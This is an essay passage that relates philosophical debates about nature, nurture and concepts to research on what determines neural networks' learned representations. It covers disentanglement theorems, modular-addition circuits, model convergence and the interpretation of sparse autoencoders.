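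Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the height of a single plant. Lewontin replies that the result depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. The same is true of our networks. Network 2 would beat network 1 by an average of 12 points if nine out of ten models in a survey used dataset A, and by 28 if nine out of ten used dataset B, even though the networks themselves would be the same in both surveys.

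Lewontin allows one exception, for causes whose effects add up. If the best model in our table had scored 70%, changing the data would add 10 points with either network, and changing the network would add 10 points with either dataset. We could then divide the 20-point improvement equally between the data and the network. But this would divide only the difference between two models, not everything a model can do.

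Quine hoped to find "man's net contribution" by subtraction. We can change a learned model's training data or its organisation and train it again, which Quine could not do with people. But we still can't find the network's net contribution by subtraction unless the effects of the data and the organisation are additive.

### What the data alone cannot decide

We can still ask whether the data determine which concepts a network learns. Suppose a program draws discs that vary in size and brightness, and a network receives the pictures without labels. We might hope the network will develop one internal variable for size and another for brightness, which researchers call a *disentangled* representation.

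Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the pictures alone can't guarantee this. They showed that for two or more independent factors *z* with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible recodings *f* in which each new factor depends on all of the old ones, yet *f*(*z*) has exactly the same probability distribution as *z*. A program that drew its pictures from the recoded factors would therefore produce the same pictures just as often.

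The simplest case has two factors that each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We can recode them by rotating their axes 45 degrees:

1. Let *z*₁ be a disc's size and *z*₂ its brightness, each measured from the average.
2. Define two new factors, *u*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2.
3. Each new factor is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
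4. The covariance of *u*₁ and *u*₂ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because the two are jointly Gaussian, it follows that they are independent.
5. So *u*₁ and *u*₂ have the same joint distribution as *z*₁ and *z*₂.
6. We can recover the old factors, since *z*₁ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/√2.

A disc with size 1 and brightness 1 has *u*₁ = 0 and *u*₂ ≈ 1.41. If *u*₁ goes up by one unit, the disc gets larger by about 0.71 and darker by about 0.71. A concept of *u*₁ would seem odd to us, much as "grue" does. But a collection of pictures, however large, can't show that the program used size and brightness rather than *u*₁ and *u*₂.

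Rotation doesn't work directly for every distribution. If both factors are uniform, for example, their possible values fill a square, and a rotated square doesn't cover the same points. But we can stretch each factor's scale until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The resulting recoding is curved and fills the original square evenly.

Something other than the data has to select the concepts, but this fits Kant's view only in part. He thought that we couldn't know objects at all without the categories, whereas a network that used *u*₁ and *u*₂ would describe the pictures just as accurately. A preference for size and brightness also gives the right answer only if the program used them. Locatello and colleagues therefore say that we need assumptions about both the network and the data. A developer who picks a network because its preferences match the world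 is like the creator in Kant's example, who implants habits of thought that match the laws of nature.

The theorem also applies only to a learner that passively receives unlabelled pictures. A learner that could turn the program's brightness dial would see brightness change while size stayed the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have, and that this structure could bias a network towards one solution in practice.

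Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods with six settings each, and trained every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other chance events in training. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together accounted for 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

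As Lewontin would warn, these percentages don't measure what share of a model's concepts comes from each cause. All the models had the same architecture, so architecture explained none of the variation, even though no model could represent anything without one. The causes also interacted. A setting the researchers chose for its score on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on that dataset with a new seed, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset.

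### When the data do fix the representation

Labels give a network more information. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to sort images into classes. They assumed that each class has a typical combination of hidden factors, with its members scattered around that combination in a certain bell-shaped distribution, and that different combinations always give different images. They also assumed enough classes, well spread out. Under these assumptions, they proved that a network that sorts as well as possible will represent the true factors *up to a linear transformation*, which means that each internal variable is a weighted sum of the factors.

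This result rules out curved recodings but not the 45-degree rotation, because *u*₁ and *u*₂ are weighted sums of size and brightness. The data then determine which space of differences the network represents, but not which directions in that space count as separate concepts.

In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues with five hidden factors and 100 classes, linear formulas predicted 99.8% of the variation in the true factors from the network's internal variables. The figure fell to 82.1% with twenty factors, and to 65.5% when the members of each class were very close together. They also tested two kinds of network on standard image collections. On one collection, an object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with the value predicted from a convolutional network and 0.89 with the value from a plainer one. On a collection of car images, the plainer network better captured the height from which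 the car was seen, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.78. Which network represents the factors better can therefore depend on the data.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, show that the size of the network also matters. If it has at least as many internal dimensions as there are hidden factors relevant to its task, the best representation is linear in those factors. If it has fewer, the best representation is usually a curved distortion of them. They tested networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions on a task with eight relevant factors. With fewer than eight dimensions, networks that could bend the representation did better than those that couldn't. With eight or more, both kinds did almost perfectly.

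They also ran a two-by-two experiment to test whether each unit in a network would come to represent a single factor. The hidden factors in the data either lay on a sphere or were *sparse*, here meaning never negative and usually small. The network's final layer either could or could not have negative activity.

| | Factors on a sphere | Sparse factors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity can be negative | Each unit mixes several factors | Each unit mixes several factors |
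| Activity can't be negative | Each unit mixes several factors | Each unit represents one factor |

This is partly because *u*₁ is negative whenever a disc's brightness exceeds its size, even if size and brightness are never negative themselves, so a unit whose activity can't fall below zero can't represent it. Zhou and Klindt must also assume in their proof that the network keeps its total activity low, to exclude other mixtures. In their experiment, changing only the data or only the network made no difference to the outcome, while changing both produced units that each represented one factor. Because both changes were needed, the result can't be divided into a share from the data and a share from the network.

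These theorems describe networks that do their task perfectly, which real networks don't. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are only nearly the same, within a family of models that includes language models. If two such models have final layers of the same size, make full use of them, and give exactly the same probabilities for every next token, their final representations are the same up to a linear transformation. But if the probabilities differ even slightly, the representations may be very different.

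The same researchers trained a network twice to recognise ten kinds of thing in small photographs. The two versions had similar errors, 1.19 and 1.18 on the usual measure. But their representations scored only 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that a linear transformation takes one into the other. Trucks lay between cars and ships in the first version, and between cars and horses in the second. The data and network design were the same, so the difference came from chance events in training. In a separate experiment with simpler data, the representations of wider networks matched each other more closely.

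The training method can also affect which concepts a model learns. Developers often train a small "student" network to copy a larger "teacher". *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained to match the teacher's probabilities with students trained to match the raw scores from which the teacher calculates those probabilities. Students trained on probabilities could give nearly the same answers as the teacher and still lack concepts that a simple probe could find in the teacher. Students trained on raw scores kept more of these concepts. An error in a tiny probability barely affects how closely the probabilities match overall, but it can correspond to a large difference in the raw scores.

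### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can study a network's contribution most closely when the task is small enough to analyse completely. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add whole numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. On an ordinary clock face, 8 + 6 = 2. The networks never saw a clock, but they usually arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they then used one of two methods:

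- In the *Clock* method, the network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. To do this it has to multiply, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
- In the *Pizza* method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the disc in which the midpoint lies.

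The Pizza method works badly for numbers on opposite or nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks compensated by using several circles at once.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network that had adjustable attention with one that didn't. Attention lets a network weight the parts of its input according to what they contain, and it makes multiplication easier. The researchers measured how far the score for the correct answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The network without adjustable attention scored 0.17, as the Pizza method predicts, and the other scored 0.85. They also measured how similar the effects on the answer were when they slightly changed each number's vector. The similarity was 99.37%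 in the network without adjustable attention and 33.36% in the other. This seemed a clear case of networks learning to represent numbers differently from the same data because their designs differed.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the methods are really one. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Because 59 is prime, the networks can't use exact remainders. Instead, groups of units respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals. In one group, a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it.

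Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They looked at all the units in a group together, just after the point where the Clock and Pizza methods were supposed to diverge. Both networks had arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc, which was expected only of the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

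But the architecture still made a difference in another comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the vectors for the two numbers side by side, instead of adding them first. It arranged the pairs on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, and needed four dimensions of about equal importance. A network that starts by adding the two vectors produces the same vector for 8 + 6 and 6 + 8, so its builders have already given it the principle that order doesn't matter. The network with the torus has to learn this from examples, because it receives the numbers in order.

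The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so we can describe exactly how the two representations are related. Davidson could accept differences in concepts like this one. The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza also shows how much the answer depends on the level of description. The two networks differ on the measurements from 2023 but share a disc and an abstract method. People who disagree about whether the networks have the same concept of addition may agree about everything the networks do.

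### A program with Kant's conditions built in

Richard Evans and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021). They built Kantian conditions into a program from the beginning and called it the Apperception Engine, after Kant's word for self-awareness. It receives a short series of sensor readings and searches for a set of objects, properties and laws that would explain them. It accepts an explanation only if this has four kinds of unity:

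1. Some chain of relations connects every object with every other.
2. Each property excludes some alternative, as being on excludes being off.
3. The state of the world at each moment obeys these exclusions.
4. Laws connect each state with the one after it.

Suppose a lamp flashes on, off, on, off. The program has to find a law by which each state leads to the next, not just list the readings, and its explanation may include a hidden object that the sensors don't detect. It can then predict later readings and fill in missing ones. Evans and colleagues tested the program on simple tunes, on objects that pass behind others, and on number and letter series from intelligence tests. Although it had very little data, it did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, and it matched human performance on the intelligence tests.

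Kant claimed that every mind that depends on the senses needs his conditions. The engine shows only that conditions like them can help a learner. Language models learn from text without any rule that requires a law for every change, though they need far more data. The engine's readings in these tests also came already divided into separate sensors with definite values, so it did not have to make objects out of an uncombined manifold. The conditions required the engine to find *some* law for the lamp, but the readings determined which law it found. This is close to Kant's distinction between the principle that every event has a cause and the particular laws that we learn from experience.

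### Why models come to agree

If different networks develop the same concepts, a natural explanation is that the concepts come from the data, or from the world behind the data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. They tested this by checking whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

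Later results support part of the hypothesis. Jha and colleagues' converter could match the vectors of different text models without any paired examples. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared 67 language models on a "reverse dictionary" task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word. Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar patterns of relations among their concepts. The patterns of models that got less than 50% right differed from those of the more accurate models and from one another.

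Xu and colleagues looked most closely at LLaMA3-70B, whose accuracy rose from 79.5% after one example of the task to 89.5% after 24. They also gave it a misleading example that paired a description with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word. This suggests that the model uses relations among concepts and does not simply look up each description separately.

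The model's concepts also resembled ours. When people rated how similar pairs of words were, their ratings correlated at 0.776 with similarities in the model, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing.

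These results show that text contains enough information for a network to learn much of the structure of human concepts without seeing or touching anything. They don't show that the world forces this structure on any learner, because people with human concepts wrote the text. A model that groups whales with mammals may have learned to do so from the way biologists classify them rather than from the features of whales themselves.

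They also don't show that the network contributes little. The models that Xu and colleagues compared were all built for the same task and had broadly similar designs, and a cause that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation, however important it is. Huh and colleagues attributed convergence partly to the networks, suggesting that larger networks are better able to find a shared solution and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

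Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the world, just as thermometers from a faulty batch can agree on the wrong temperature. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call a representation *statistically* identifiable if training always leads to the same one, apart from simple changes such as rotation. It is *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Proving structural identifiability takes extra assumptions about how the data arose, so convergence between models is direct evidence only for statistical identifiability.

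Nelson and colleagues show that a standard statistical method can often remove the remaining rotation by looking for directions in which the internal variables are independent. The method doesn't work for two Gaussian factors, because those are independent in every direction, but real data are often less symmetrical. When the researchers applied it to a large model of microscope images, it separated biological differences between cells from differences due to the batches in which laboratories had processed them. The data contained both kinds of difference, although biologists were interested only in the biological ones.

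The training task partly determines which distinctions a model learns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a language model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so helps it predict the next token. They compare this with the American pragmatists' view that we test ideas by their consequences. It is also close to C. I. Lewis's view that people keep or drop concepts according to their usefulness. A model won't learn a distinction that never helps with its task, even if the distinction is present in the data and easy for the network to draw.

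### What the interpreter's tools contribute

So far we have assumed that researchers can tell which concepts a model has. A common tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activity in the model as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers, or another language model, then look at the texts that activate each item and try to identify what those texts have in common. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers used this tool to find an item for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The item responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

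In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same tool to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They report in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that the resulting features scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models, across many model sizes.

An untrained network can't have learned the concept of a bridge, but it still turns different tokens into different patterns of activity, so an item might respond whenever the word "bridge" appears. The order the tool finds could then come from the text and from the tool's bias toward short combinations. Reizinger and colleagues found something similar with photographs. Simple probes could often use an untrained network, or even the image file itself, to detect whether an image was unusually dark or bright.

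Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high interpretability score is not enough evidence of a learned concept. This does not mean that all the items found in trained models are illusions. The case for the Golden Gate Bridge item is stronger because it rests on other tests. Beckmann and Queloz report that the item's strongest responses were only to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers increased the item's activity, the model brought up the bridge even when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

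Davidson's interpreter starts from the principle of charity and can check her interpretation against what the speaker says next. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder also start with an assumption, that the model's activity breaks down into a few meaningful parts at a time. They can check it by changing those parts and watching what the model does, and by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy gives an equally good result, they have no reason to attribute the concepts they found to the model's training.
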